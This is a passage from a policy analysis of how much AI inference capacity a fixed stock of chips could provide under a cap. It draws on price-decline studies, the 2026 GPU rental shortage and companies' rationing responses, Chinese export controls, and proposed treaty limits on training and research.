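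The effect of competition is harder to remove from the price data. Profit margins on open models could also have fallen during the period, and some sellers may have charged less than their costs to win customers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) dates the start of a price war to May 2024, almost exactly when the data used by Gundlach and colleagues begin. In that month OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens, and DeepSeek entered the market with a model priced at $0.14.

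A price can also drop sharply when a rival arrives, even if no chip has become faster. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek launched R1 at $0.55. Du takes this as a sign of market power, arguing that no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. That probably goes too far, because R1 may also have needed less computation than o1. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the 27× gap was profit.

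### What the 3× includes

The remaining 3× covers almost everything an operator can change without new chips, such as better small models, distillation, quantization, faster serving software and fuller batches. It therefore overlaps with nearly all the gains that researchers have measured separately, so it shouldn't be multiplied by them.

Some of the 3× may also depend on newer chips, even though the calculation divides out their lower cost per operation. If a seller lowered its price by running a 4-bit model on new Blackwells, the correction would remove the average hardware improvement but not the extra gain from those chips' 4-bit arithmetic, which a country with only H100s would not get.

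Developers can also reduce inference computation by using more computation in training. They can train a small model for much longer than usual, or first train a large model and distil it into a smaller one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference computation tenfold in these ways takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. A country that couldn't import such models would have to take chips away from serving to train them.

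The estimate applies only to the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, the cost of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and after the hardware correction it rose slightly. They think developers optimized the other models for different goals, such as speed or skills the benchmark doesn't test. This is plausible, but if so, users who need those qualities may not have been getting 3× more for their money each year.

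### Simple and difficult tasks

Costs fell much faster for difficult tasks than for simple ones. Gundlach and colleagues also sorted models into bands by their science scores and tracked the cheapest models in each band. The cost of running the benchmark fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 a year in the lowest.

These figures still include the effect of cheaper hardware. Dividing by 1.43 to remove that effect leaves about 22× a year in the top band and 1.2× in the bottom one. For the least demanding work, cheaper chips may explain half to two-thirds of the decline, measured on a logarithmic scale, depending on which hardware correction is right. If a country mainly used AI for simple tasks, such as sorting customer emails, the amount of work its fixed stock of chips could do might grow quite slowly.

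The 22× figure is also unsafe to use in planning for demanding work. Very few models had reached the top band by November 2025, and the first to do so tend to be large and expensive, so prices fall steeply over a short period when cheaper models follow. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may be using distillation and mixture-of-experts designs more in capable models. In one of the middle bands, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones, which they interpret as an effect of competition.

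An energy study provides a rough check on these rates. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it found a 3.1× gain from 2023 to 2025 in models that run on local devices, after controlling for hardware. They compare this with their own 3×, but a 3.1× gain over two years is about 1.8× a year, which is closer to the rate for simple tasks than to the main estimate.

### How uncertain the estimate is

After the hardware correction, the science estimate has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8× a year. Tadepalli examined the estimate in October 2026 in a study of whether AI could speed up its own development without extra chips. He combined it with three others that measure how much less computation training needs to reach a given performance, and he collected no new prices.

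| Estimate | Gain per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models, after the hardware correction | 3.2× | One half |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | One sixth |
| Retraining old model designs with and without later improvements | 1.1× | One sixth |
| Training models to recognize images | 2.5× | One sixth |

These average 2.5× a year on a logarithmic scale, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. After three years at these rates, a fixed stock of chips could complete 3.5 times as many tasks at the low end, 16 times as many at the central estimate and about 430 times as many at the high end. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined.

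Tadepalli added the training estimates because the price study covers few open models, a short period and only two benchmarks. The training studies span about a decade and measure computation directly. But they measure the wrong thing for a chip cap, because a model that takes less computation to train doesn't necessarily take less to run. The 1.1× estimate lowers the average a good deal, and it counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale.

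The best single estimate is therefore still that a fixed stock of accelerators would gain about 3× a year from better models and software combined, but 1.5× is well within the range of the evidence. The data end in November 2025, before the release of most models that people were using a year later.

### Why earlier estimates were so much higher

Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI used prices up to February 2025 and warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist.

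Epoch AI's estimate differs from the newer 5 to 10× figure partly because Epoch AI compared prices per million tokens instead of costs per task. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens on each question, the cost of an answer only halves. Reasoning models made this distinction much more important because they write long chains of working before they answer.

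The period matters even more for GPT-4. Epoch AI's table lists the model at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. A year later, Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku matched its science score for $0.50, a 75× drop. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher than both for $0.12, a further drop of only 4.2× over nine months, or about 6× a year. Most of the decline therefore happened before April 2024, when the data Gundlach and colleagues used begin, and the later pace agrees with theirs.

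Small samples explain the most extreme rates. The 900× rate appears to come from four models that scored at least as well as GPT-4o on science questions. Their price did fall by a factor of 62 between May and December 2024, from $7.50 to $0.12, but a line fitted to four models over seven months and extended to a full year is a poor basis for a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

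### The best models are getting more expensive to run

Prices have fallen much less for buyers who always want the most capable model. Du compiled 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted them into three tiers. Economy prices halved every 1.10 years and mid-tier prices every 1.55 years. Flagship prices showed no clear trend. They halved every 3.6 years on the best-fitting curve, but that curve explained only 3% of the variation.

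This finding partly reflects how Du defines the tiers. A model counts as a flagship mainly if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a top model that drops to $4 leaves the tier and its price cut doesn't appear in the flagship series. The trends in the other tiers are also loose, explaining 19% and 31% of the variation. Du also doesn't hold quality constant within a tier. If flagship prices stay flat for three years, the same money may buy a far better model at the end than at the beginning, so the result is compatible with a rapid fall in the cost of any fixed score.

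Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of top performance more directly by tracking the cost of running the record-holding model on each benchmark. That cost rose by 3 to 18× a year. Prices per token fell over the same period, but record-setting models were larger and used many more tokens. If tokens become 10× cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100× as much inference, the total cost rises 10×. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the reasoning test ARC-AGI.

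Since a dollar bought more computing every year, the computing used to set these records probably grew faster than the spending. The estimate is rough, because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark and their prices include unknown profit margins.

Not all progress required higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast best-value models improved when the cost of running the benchmark was held constant and when it could vary. At constant cost, scores rose about half as fast on graduate-level science and more than 80% as fast on competition math and software problems. A country that spent the same amount per task would therefore have kept getting better answers, particularly in math and programming, although some of that improvement came from cheaper chips.

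The outcome under a cap depends on how many users insist on the newest models. Suppose that users ask for the same number of tasks next year and that chip time is proportional to cost. Work that stays at this year's quality then needs a third as much chip time, and work that moves to the new best model needs three times as much. If the work that moves accounts for a quarter of this year's chip time, it cancels the year's efficiency gain, and total chip time stays the same (0.75 ÷ 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1). If the best model's running cost rises 18× instead, work accounting for less than 4% of this year's chip time is enough to cancel the gain.

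## What companies did when chips ran short

In early 2026 several large AI companies couldn't get enough chips to serve all their customers. Chinese companies have faced a different kind of shortage since the United States began restricting chip exports in 2022. Both shortages are evidence of how operators respond when they can't easily add accelerators, although neither was a chip cap.

Getting more work from the same chips counts as slack, as does persuading users to move to hours when chips would have been idle. Giving worse answers or refusing requests does not count, because it frees chips without meeting more of the demand.

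### The run on chips

One-year rental contracts for H100s had fallen to $1.70 per GPU-hour by October 2025. By March 2026 the price was $2.35, almost 40% higher, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Most observers had expected the price to fall, because newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from coding agents, open models, and image and video generation. Part of the rise came from supply, as memory prices jumped, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

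Rental companies had plenty of spare GPUs before late 2025, but buyers took most of them in January and February. By March, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. SemiAnalysis benefits from interest in the shortage because it helps AI companies find chips to rent and sells price data. But rents rose even faster on another index, Ornn, where the investor Tunguz (2026) reported that B200 rents went from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring.

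The shortage made some owners and renters more careful with chips. A few renters divided their clusters and sublet the parts. Owners also kept old chips in service, and some H100 contracts were renewed for four years.

The shortage also gave renters a reason to hoard GPUs. Customers normally return on-demand GPUs to a shared pool after use, but they refused to release them even after prices rose, presumably because they doubted they could get them back. Nobody has published how busy those chips were. If many sat idle between jobs, the shortage reduced the hours chips spent serving requests.

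### Rationing by quota and hour

The companies that sell AI services responded in several ways.

| Response | When | Effect | Does it count as slack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubled usage limits outside peak hours | March 2026 | Moved use to another hour | Yes |
| Anthropic tightened limits at peak hours | March 26, 2026 | Moved some use and refused some | Partly |
| Anthropic stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate plans | Spring 2026 | Refused demand at the old price | No |
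| Anthropic lowered a default thinking setting in Claude Code | Early 2026 | May have lowered quality | Only where answers stayed as good |
| OpenAI decided to close its video service, Sora | March 24, 2026 | Refused demand | No |
| SpaceX rented a troubled data center to Anthropic | By June 2026 | Gave existing chips to a company that could use them | Probably, for the country as a whole |

Anthropic's subscribers get one allowance for each five-hour session and another for each week. On March 26, Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, announced that session allowances would run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. That is 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York, when much of Europe is also at work. Weekly allowances stayed the same, so subscribers who could work at other times lost no total usage.

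Shihipar advised people to run large background jobs outside peak hours. Days earlier, Anthropic had offered a temporary promotion that doubled the limits outside those hours, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026).

To see how much such a move can gain, suppose a service can handle 120 requests an hour. It gets 130 an hour during six peak hours and 80 an hour during the other eighteen.

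- If nobody moves, the service turns away 10 requests an hour at the peak and answers 2,160 in the day.
- If those 60 requests move to quieter hours, it answers all 2,220, a gain of just under 3%.
- If users would accept any hour at all, total demand could grow by another 30%, to 2,880 requests, before anyone had to go without.

The immediate gain is small because only the excess demand has to move. The larger gain depends on people waiting until night for answers, which is hard for a programmer using Claude interactively at work.

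Some of Anthropic's customers evidently got less compute than they wanted. Shihipar expected about 7% of users to hit session limits that they wouldn't have hit before. On the most expensive plan, the figure was only about 2%, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), so the quota partly rationed use by price. Because heavy users consume far more than average, the 7% of users could account for a much larger share of chip time. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that some of the heaviest users reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes.

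Shihipar also wrote, in a post quoted by Claw Times, that Anthropic had "landed a lot of efficiency wins" to offset the change, but he gave no figures. The remark is still useful evidence, because a company with skilled engineers and a strong incentive to get more from its chips became more efficient and had to ration anyway.

### Rationing by price and quality

Flat-rate subscriptions work badly when chips are scarce. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told Scientific American that someone who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Under a flat fee, that person pays nothing extra and has no reason to use the model less. Heim thought companies preferred usage limits to higher prices at that stage because limits let everyone keep using the product.

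Anthropic moved toward charging by use when it stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on subscription allowances. Agents can run a model for hours without human input, so their owners can use far more than a flat fee covers. The change may have removed some low-value work, but it didn't increase the amount of inference the chips could serve.

Some weeks before the March quotas, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic had lowered the default amount of thinking. The shortage is a plausible explanation, but Scientific American doesn't give a reason. The change is an efficiency gain only if the shorter answers are just as good. If users have to ask again, the saving shrinks or disappears. Outsiders can't tell which happened more often without the success rates from before and after the change.

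The same uncertainty applies to smaller default models. Heim said that Anthropic had begun to default to Claude Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model, and that ChatGPT's automatic mode chooses a model for each question. He thought people were wasting the strongest models on trivial requests. But people with difficult questions also get the default if they never change the setting.

### Closing a whole service

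OpenAI announced on March 24 that it would close Sora, which had reached the top of the iPhone App Store after its launch the previous September. The company's statement mentioned growing demand for computing, and CNN reported that OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) says the company was narrowing its focus to save staff and chips.

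Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* cites a more specific account from the Wall Street Journal, which says OpenAI was desperate to free computing for its coding and business products, and that this mattered more in the decision than Sora's costs or copyright problems. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was growing quickly by then, and soon four million developers were using it each week.

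This response probably raised the value of what OpenAI's chips produced, since businesses pay well for programming help. But people who wanted videos from OpenAI got none, and programmers could gain those chips only if other users lost them. A government facing a cap could likewise keep the most important uses supplied for a long time by shutting down others, and statistics that covered only the protected uses would show no shortage.

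### Chips kept for research

Anthropic rationed its customers while using most of its computing for research and development. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and by one estimate less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Heim cited a similar estimate for the industry, with around 60% of computing going to research and development.

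If spending is a fair guide to chip time, Anthropic could have more than tripled its serving capacity by using its chips for nothing else. It evidently preferred to displease some customers rather than fall behind in research. The peak-hour quotas are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had run out of ways to serve customers, and better evidence of how much of its capacity it was willing to give them.

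If a cap on chips allowed training, companies could choose to train models with chips that could otherwise serve customers, so a country might see unmet demand for inference long before its chips were physically unable to supply it. If the cap also banned most training, those chips could go to customers.

### Relief from another company's chips

Anthropic stopped lowering Claude Code's usage limits at peak hours and doubled its five-hour limits after agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the higher limits to this and other computing deals. The deal was public by June 12, so the tighter peak-hour limits lasted less than three months.

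Renting Colossus 1 gave Anthropic more chips but added none to the United States' supply, since the chips already existed and SpaceX was struggling to use them. SpaceX, which also develops the chatbot Grok, had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Moving the chips to a company with enough requests to keep them in use probably raised the country's total output, although neither company has published how heavily they were used before.

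Anthropic wanted the GPUs badly enough to pay $1.25 billion a month for 220,000 of them. That is about $7.80 per GPU-hour, more than three times the March price of an H100 on a one-year contract, though some of the GPUs may have been newer and more valuable than H100s.

High rents also changed how SpaceX treated its own projects. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk pushed aside internal work such as the image generator Grok Imagine and warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs. The warning may have reduced waste, but cutting back Grok Imagine only moved chips from one set of users to another.

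### An uneven recovery in late 2026

By late November, some rents were falling. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a SemiAnalysis report to clients. SpaceX had cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to others for around $5, 23% below the market rate. On the Ornn index, B300 rents had dropped 24% since mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

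Rents were still far above their spring level. The market rate for an H200 was $6.53 in late November, up from about $3.15 in April, according to figures Tunguz reported for that month. If the two rates are comparable, H200s cost about twice as much to rent after the "cooldown" as at the height of the spring shortage.

Customers were also still hitting limits. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The share was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience, who published the figures. Plan allowances exist even when chips are plentiful, so scarcity didn't cause all of these problems, but the gap between Claude and the others suggests that Anthropic was still short of chips.

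Despite being in that position, the company gave back 50,000 GPUs, presumably because it had newer chips arriving that produce tokens more cheaply. The type of cluster also matters. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk as saying that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. He was responding to bad news about his own company, but the pattern fits the technical evidence, since large mixture-of-experts models run best on many chips with fast links. A country could have spare chips in small clusters while facing a severe shortage of large clusters.

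Prices also hint at efficiency gains. Parekh notes that B200 rents rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. If Anthropic paid market rents and kept the same profit margin, each chip-hour would have had to produce 2.9 times as many tokens as before (1.48 ÷ 0.51). Either assumption could be wrong, because Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips, agreed many of its contracts earlier, and may have accepted lower margins to win customers.

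### Chinese companies under export controls

The first American controls limited how fast chips could calculate and how fast they could exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed under the limits until the rules tightened in October 2023, and then with the H20. The H20 was still well suited to inference. It has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes versus 80) and reads it faster (4 terabytes per second versus 3.4). Somala, in *Ban the H20*, reports that its peak token output is 20% higher than the H100's on certain workloads, and cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China.

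Somala makes the strongest case that Chinese companies used efficiency to overcome scarcity, in a piece arguing for tighter export controls. DeepSeek combined a mixture-of-experts design, low-precision weights and multi-head latent attention, which he says cuts the KV cache by over 90%. It also tuned its software for Huawei's Ascend 910C and got 60% of the H100's inference performance. Somala calculates that if export controls left China with one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, but Chinese models were 30 times as efficient, China could run twice as much inference.

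The calculation depends on a 30× advantage that nobody has measured. Somala bases it on the 27-fold price gap between R1 and o1, which includes OpenAI's profit. If the true advantage were 3×, the same 15-fold shortage would leave China with a fifth of America's inference. DeepSeek also published its model and methods, so American operators could remove the advantage by using them on their own, more numerous chips.

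It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from export controls. Multi-head latent attention does more arithmetic to reduce memory traffic, yet the H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth and is short of arithmetic speed. Somala himself notes that the design widens the gap between the best chips and older ones on short and medium inputs. The design looks more like a generally good idea than an adaptation to the chips China was allowed to buy.

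The serving systems are better evidence. Three of the largest measured savings in working fleets came from Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group, and two of the three involved H20s. Chinese companies had a strong reason to look for such savings, although they may also publish more than American ones. Alibaba had been using over five times as many GPUs for some models as those models later needed, so scarcity had not forced it to be careful from the start.

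Some of China's chips were also idle because many companies bought GPUs during a rush to build language models in 2023 and then gave up. Somala cites an Alibaba Cloud researcher, An Lin, who said that many supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were scattered groups of unconnected GPUs. These were poorly suited to training but could serve smaller models. Using them increased the amount of inference the existing stock could serve, but a country could make that gain only once.

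### Signs that China was still short

Rising prices suggest that efficiency gains didn't make up for the shortage. The market research firm TrendForce relays a report that H100 rents in China rose by roughly half, from 50,000–60,000 yuan to 80,000–90,000. An H200 system that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices for export-restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

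The export controls explain only part of these increases, because rents were rising everywhere at the time and TrendForce's source blames more expensive memory and other components. The black-market prices are stronger evidence, because buyers paid them despite the legal risk. Chinese AI companies also rented advanced chips in Southeast Asia until new American rules restricted the practice in November 2026. They would hardly have gone to this trouble if better software had given them all the capacity they needed.

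None of this measures a shortfall in service. A company may want more chips to train models, and a high price doesn't show how many requests went unanswered. To measure the shortfall, researchers would need records of refused requests, waiting times or quotas from the Chinese services. The two views of China are compatible, because DeepSeek and Alibaba could get unusually good results from each chip and still serve fewer people, or serve them with smaller models, than they would have with more chips.

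### Why a cap would be different

Supply kept growing throughout the 2026 shortage. *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that demand was probably growing even faster, but presents this as a personal view, not Epoch AI's. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. China's supply was growing too, from H20 imports, smuggling and its own factories. Huawei alone planned to make 400,000 Ascend 910-series chips in 2025. Somala estimates that export controls take one to two years to have their full effect, because companies stockpile chips beforehand and can use old ones for inference long after they stop being competitive for training.

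American companies also knew roughly when more chips would arrive. Anthropic had about $800 billion in chip contracts by October 2026. A company in that position can use a quota to get through a few months of shortage, and rebuilding its software to need fewer chips may not be worth the engineers' time if the new ones arrive first. These cases could therefore understate how much efficiency operators would find under a cap they expected to last.

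Some of this relief wouldn't be available under a cap. Anthropic could rent chips from SpaceX, but in a capped country, further deals would mostly move chips from one group of users to another after the first such deal had put poorly used chips to work. A cap on chips within a country's borders would still let its companies rent abroad, as Chinese companies did, unless exporters blocked them. An international agreement covering most of the world's chips would also stop them from renting abroad.

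Heim expected companies to raise prices eventually if the shortage continued. Under a cap on chips, higher prices could only lead owners to waste less and users to ask for less, whereas in an open market they also lead chip makers to build more factories.

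## Whether efficiency gains would continue under a cap

The estimate that better models and software let a fixed stock of chips serve about 3× as much inference each year is based on 2024 and 2025, when chip supply was growing quickly and companies kept training stronger models. A binding cap would change both conditions. Operators would have more reason to save chip time, but they might lose some of the training runs and experiments that produced the earlier savings.

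### Why scarcity could speed up the work

At the late-November rent of $6.53 per GPU-hour, 50,000 H200s cost about $2.9 billion a year. Software that got 10% more work from them would be worth about $290 million a year, enough to fund a large engineering team. Under a cap, rents would probably be higher, and operators couldn't wait for new chips to add capacity.

AI can also do part of the engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in the fall of 2026. Under a cap, these agents would run on the same limited stock of chips as customers' requests. But a faster serving program keeps saving chip time long after the agents finish writing it, so the work would often save more chip time than it used.

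Tadepalli modeled how far efficiency gains could go with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find further gains. Each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1× as efficient (95% interval about 1.4× to 5.7×), just above the 2× needed to keep progress from slowing. Progress sped up indefinitely in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this figure is not a probability.

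The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Under a cap, those could be the main constraint.

### How much computing the research needs

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various caps:

1. He chose five open models whose developers had described their training in detail: three generations of Meta's Llama, plus DeepSeek-V2 and V3.
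2. He listed 36 methods that the developers had used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and found the paper that introduced each one.
3. Where a paper gave enough detail, he added up the operations used to train every model in it, including those trained only for comparison.
4. He also calculated the combined arithmetic speed of the researchers' chips.

A limit of eight H100s for each researcher or company would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, was developed on a machine with eight old GPUs whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. FlashAttention, which computes attention with less data movement, needed the equivalent of 2.5 H100s. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 and would have exceeded the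 limit.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop, because they were faster ways of getting mathematically identical results. Researchers didn't have to train a whole model to check them, although they sometimes needed many chips for a short test. Much of the work on serving software is similar, because engineers can test a new kernel or scheduler on the rack that will run it without training a model.

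A national cap would be much looser than the one in Barnett's calculation. A country with 50,000 H100s could give 6,250 research groups eight each. The experiments reported in the FlashAttention paper would have taken one H100 about a week at full speed.

But these figures leave out a lot of research. Barnett counted only what appeared in the paper that introduced each method, so he missed failed experiments, earlier work that the method built on, and later tests at larger scale. He also left out innovations that closed companies kept secret and everything developers do after pretraining. The catalog therefore provides little information about distillation or other methods that mainly make finished models more efficient to run.

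On the other hand, the researchers weren't trying to save chips. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped bad ones sooner, or used fewer chips for longer. Barnett thinks a strong cap might also shift research toward ideas that need less computation.

Experiments are also getting bigger. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation grew 2.1× a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s, with 10²⁴ operations for innovations that involve substantial training. That many operations would take 1,000 H100s 12 days at full speed. A country with 50,000 H100s could run experiments of this size, though few of its universities could.

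Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, which also restricts research, so the conclusion supports his institute's position. His calculation is still good evidence that many useful ideas need few chips, but it can't show how fast a whole research field would advance with fewer chips.

### Tradable allowances

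A government could strengthen the incentive to save chips by letting companies sell computing rights they don't need. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose this for inference, modeled on markets for pollution permits. Each large company would get free allowances every year:

**allowances = computing output × benchmark × assistance factor**

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the electrical power allowed per operation. The assistance factor lets the government favor or penalize particular companies. A company that needs less than the benchmark can sell its surplus or save it for later, and one that needs more has to buy allowances or pay a heavy penalty.

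Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less computation under this system. They assume that a model's error falls as 1/*x*^*k* when a company uses *x* units of computation, that each unit costs *a*, and that an allowance for one unit sells for *b*. A company balancing errors against costs would choose:

**without trading: x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))**

**with trading: x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))**

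If *k* is 1 and both prices are 0.01, the company cuts its computation from 10 units to about 7.1, and its error rises from 0.10 to 0.14. Because the model fixes the relationship between computation and error, the proof shows only that companies buy less of something when it costs more, not that they would find better methods.

The proposed benchmark also rewards the wrong kind of saving for a country short of chips. A company could benefit by buying chips that use less power per operation, but if it halved the operations needed for each answer, its measured output would fall, and so would its later allowances. Counting completed tasks of a set quality would work better, although tasks are much harder to measure.

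An ordinary rental market already provides part of this incentive, since an owner who frees a chip can rent it to someone else. Tradable allowances would add the most incentive where a government hands out chip time that recipients couldn't otherwise resell.

### Why the gains might slow

Past efficiency gains came from a rapidly growing research effort. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4× a year. At that growth rate, all past research equals about 1.2 years of work at the current pace. If the effort stopped growing, each further year would increase the total by a smaller percentage.

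The table applies his central estimates to a country whose research effort either keeps growing or stays at its present level.

| Year | Efficiency gain if research effort grows 2.4× a year | Efficiency gain if research effort stays level |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5× | 1.9× |
| Second | 2.5× | 1.5× |
| Third | 2.5× | 1.3× |
| All three | about 16× | about 3.9× |

This calculation assumes that researchers don't duplicate one another's work. If a larger workforce duplicates more work, keeping its size constant would slow progress less than calculated. AI agents could also make up for slower hiring. Still, a cap that limited AI companies' growth could slow efficiency research even if it left plenty of chips for experiments.

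Many gains also depend on large training runs. Tadepalli cites an estimate that training became 6,930× more efficient between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6× of this came from changes whose benefit grows with training compute. If a cap stopped training runs from growing, these benefits would stop growing too. The estimate covers training, not inference, but better small models depend partly on the same methods.

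Small models also improve by learning from stronger ones. Models that fit on a gaming GPU trail the best models by 6 to 12 months on public benchmarks, so if developers stopped training stronger models, small ones might catch up within about a year. Developers could keep shrinking them after that, but there would be no stronger models for them to learn from.

Part of the 3× annual gain may come from one-off improvements. If the move to lower precision doubled throughput over the 19 months covered by the price data, it would account for about 1.55× a year. The remaining gain would be about 1.9× a year once operators had reached 4 bits.

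Competition between experiments and customers for computing power may be less of a problem if training stays legal. Anthropic put most of its computing budget into research even while it was rationing access to Claude, so companies may protect their experiments and let customers wait. Efficiency gains would then continue, but the shortage would be worse in the meantime.

### What MIRI's treaty would restrict

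A treaty could also limit efficiency research directly. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, so developers couldn't train another model on that scale under the ban.

Developers could still train small models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion tokens. But inspectors would check that runs above the lower threshold used only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist, so developers could reuse existing methods in those runs but not test better ones.

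The proposal would ban research toward superintelligence and work that makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. But they name future innovations that make much better use of inference as a major risk to the agreement. Such innovations could make existing models more capable without an illegal training run.

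The table gives the likely treatment of different kinds of efficiency work, judging from these aims.

| Work | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Filling idle hours and sharing chips between services | Allowed |
| Better caching and scheduling for existing models | Probably allowed |
| Faster kernels | Uncertain, because many also speed up training |
| Distilling existing models with known methods | Probably allowed within the training limits |
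| New model designs that need less computation | Probably restricted for general-purpose models |
| New ways to get better answers by using more inference | Probably restricted |

It would be hard to separate pretraining innovations from inference innovations. Barnett counted FlashAttention as a pretraining innovation, but it also speeds up prefill. A treaty that banned the next such method would slow inference progress too.

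Known forms of distillation could need little computation. If the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for its small R1 models averaged 10,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, well below the level that requires approval. This estimate counts the distillation as a separate run and excludes the student's original pretraining.

The treaty would leave most one-off gains available but restrict much of the research behind recurring ones, so it would be unsafe to assume that the 3× rate would continue.

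### Replacing old chips

A country at its cap might still be allowed to swap old chips for new ones. How much it gained from the swap would depend on what the cap counts.

Li found that world capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6×, so a limit on arithmetic can miss much of the growth in inference capacity. If both figures describe all installed chips and few old ones were retired, the new chips added 3.6 times the starting inference capacity but only 1.6 times the starting arithmetic capacity. They provided 2.25× as much inference per unit of arithmetic as the old stock.

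If a country at an arithmetic limit replaced a fifth of its capacity with such chips, its total inference capacity would rise by 25% (0.8 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 1.25), with no increase in arithmetic.

The table gives a second estimate, showing what a country with 50,000 H100s could gain by replacing them all with B200s. It uses SemiAnalysis's 7.1× ratio for DeepSeek-R1 at 45 tokens per second per user.

| What the cap limits | B200s the country could install | Inference capacity afterward |
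|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 50,000 | 7.1× |
| Arithmetic capacity, measured in TPP | about 21,900 | 3.1× |
| Memory bandwidth | about 21,250 | 3.0× |

A limit on the number of chips is therefore by far the loosest. Even a limit on memory bandwidth would still allow a large gain, because the B200 also has more memory and can use 4-bit arithmetic. The table may overstate the gains if the H100 software was neglected, and an operator already using 4-bit weights on H100s would gain less from switching to B200s.

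Replacing old accelerators with better ones could bring repeated gains if chip makers kept improving their designs. A cap on one small country would hardly affect chip makers. A worldwide limit on production would leave them with fewer sales to pay for new designs, and a production ban would end replacement once any stored chips ran out.

### Chip failures

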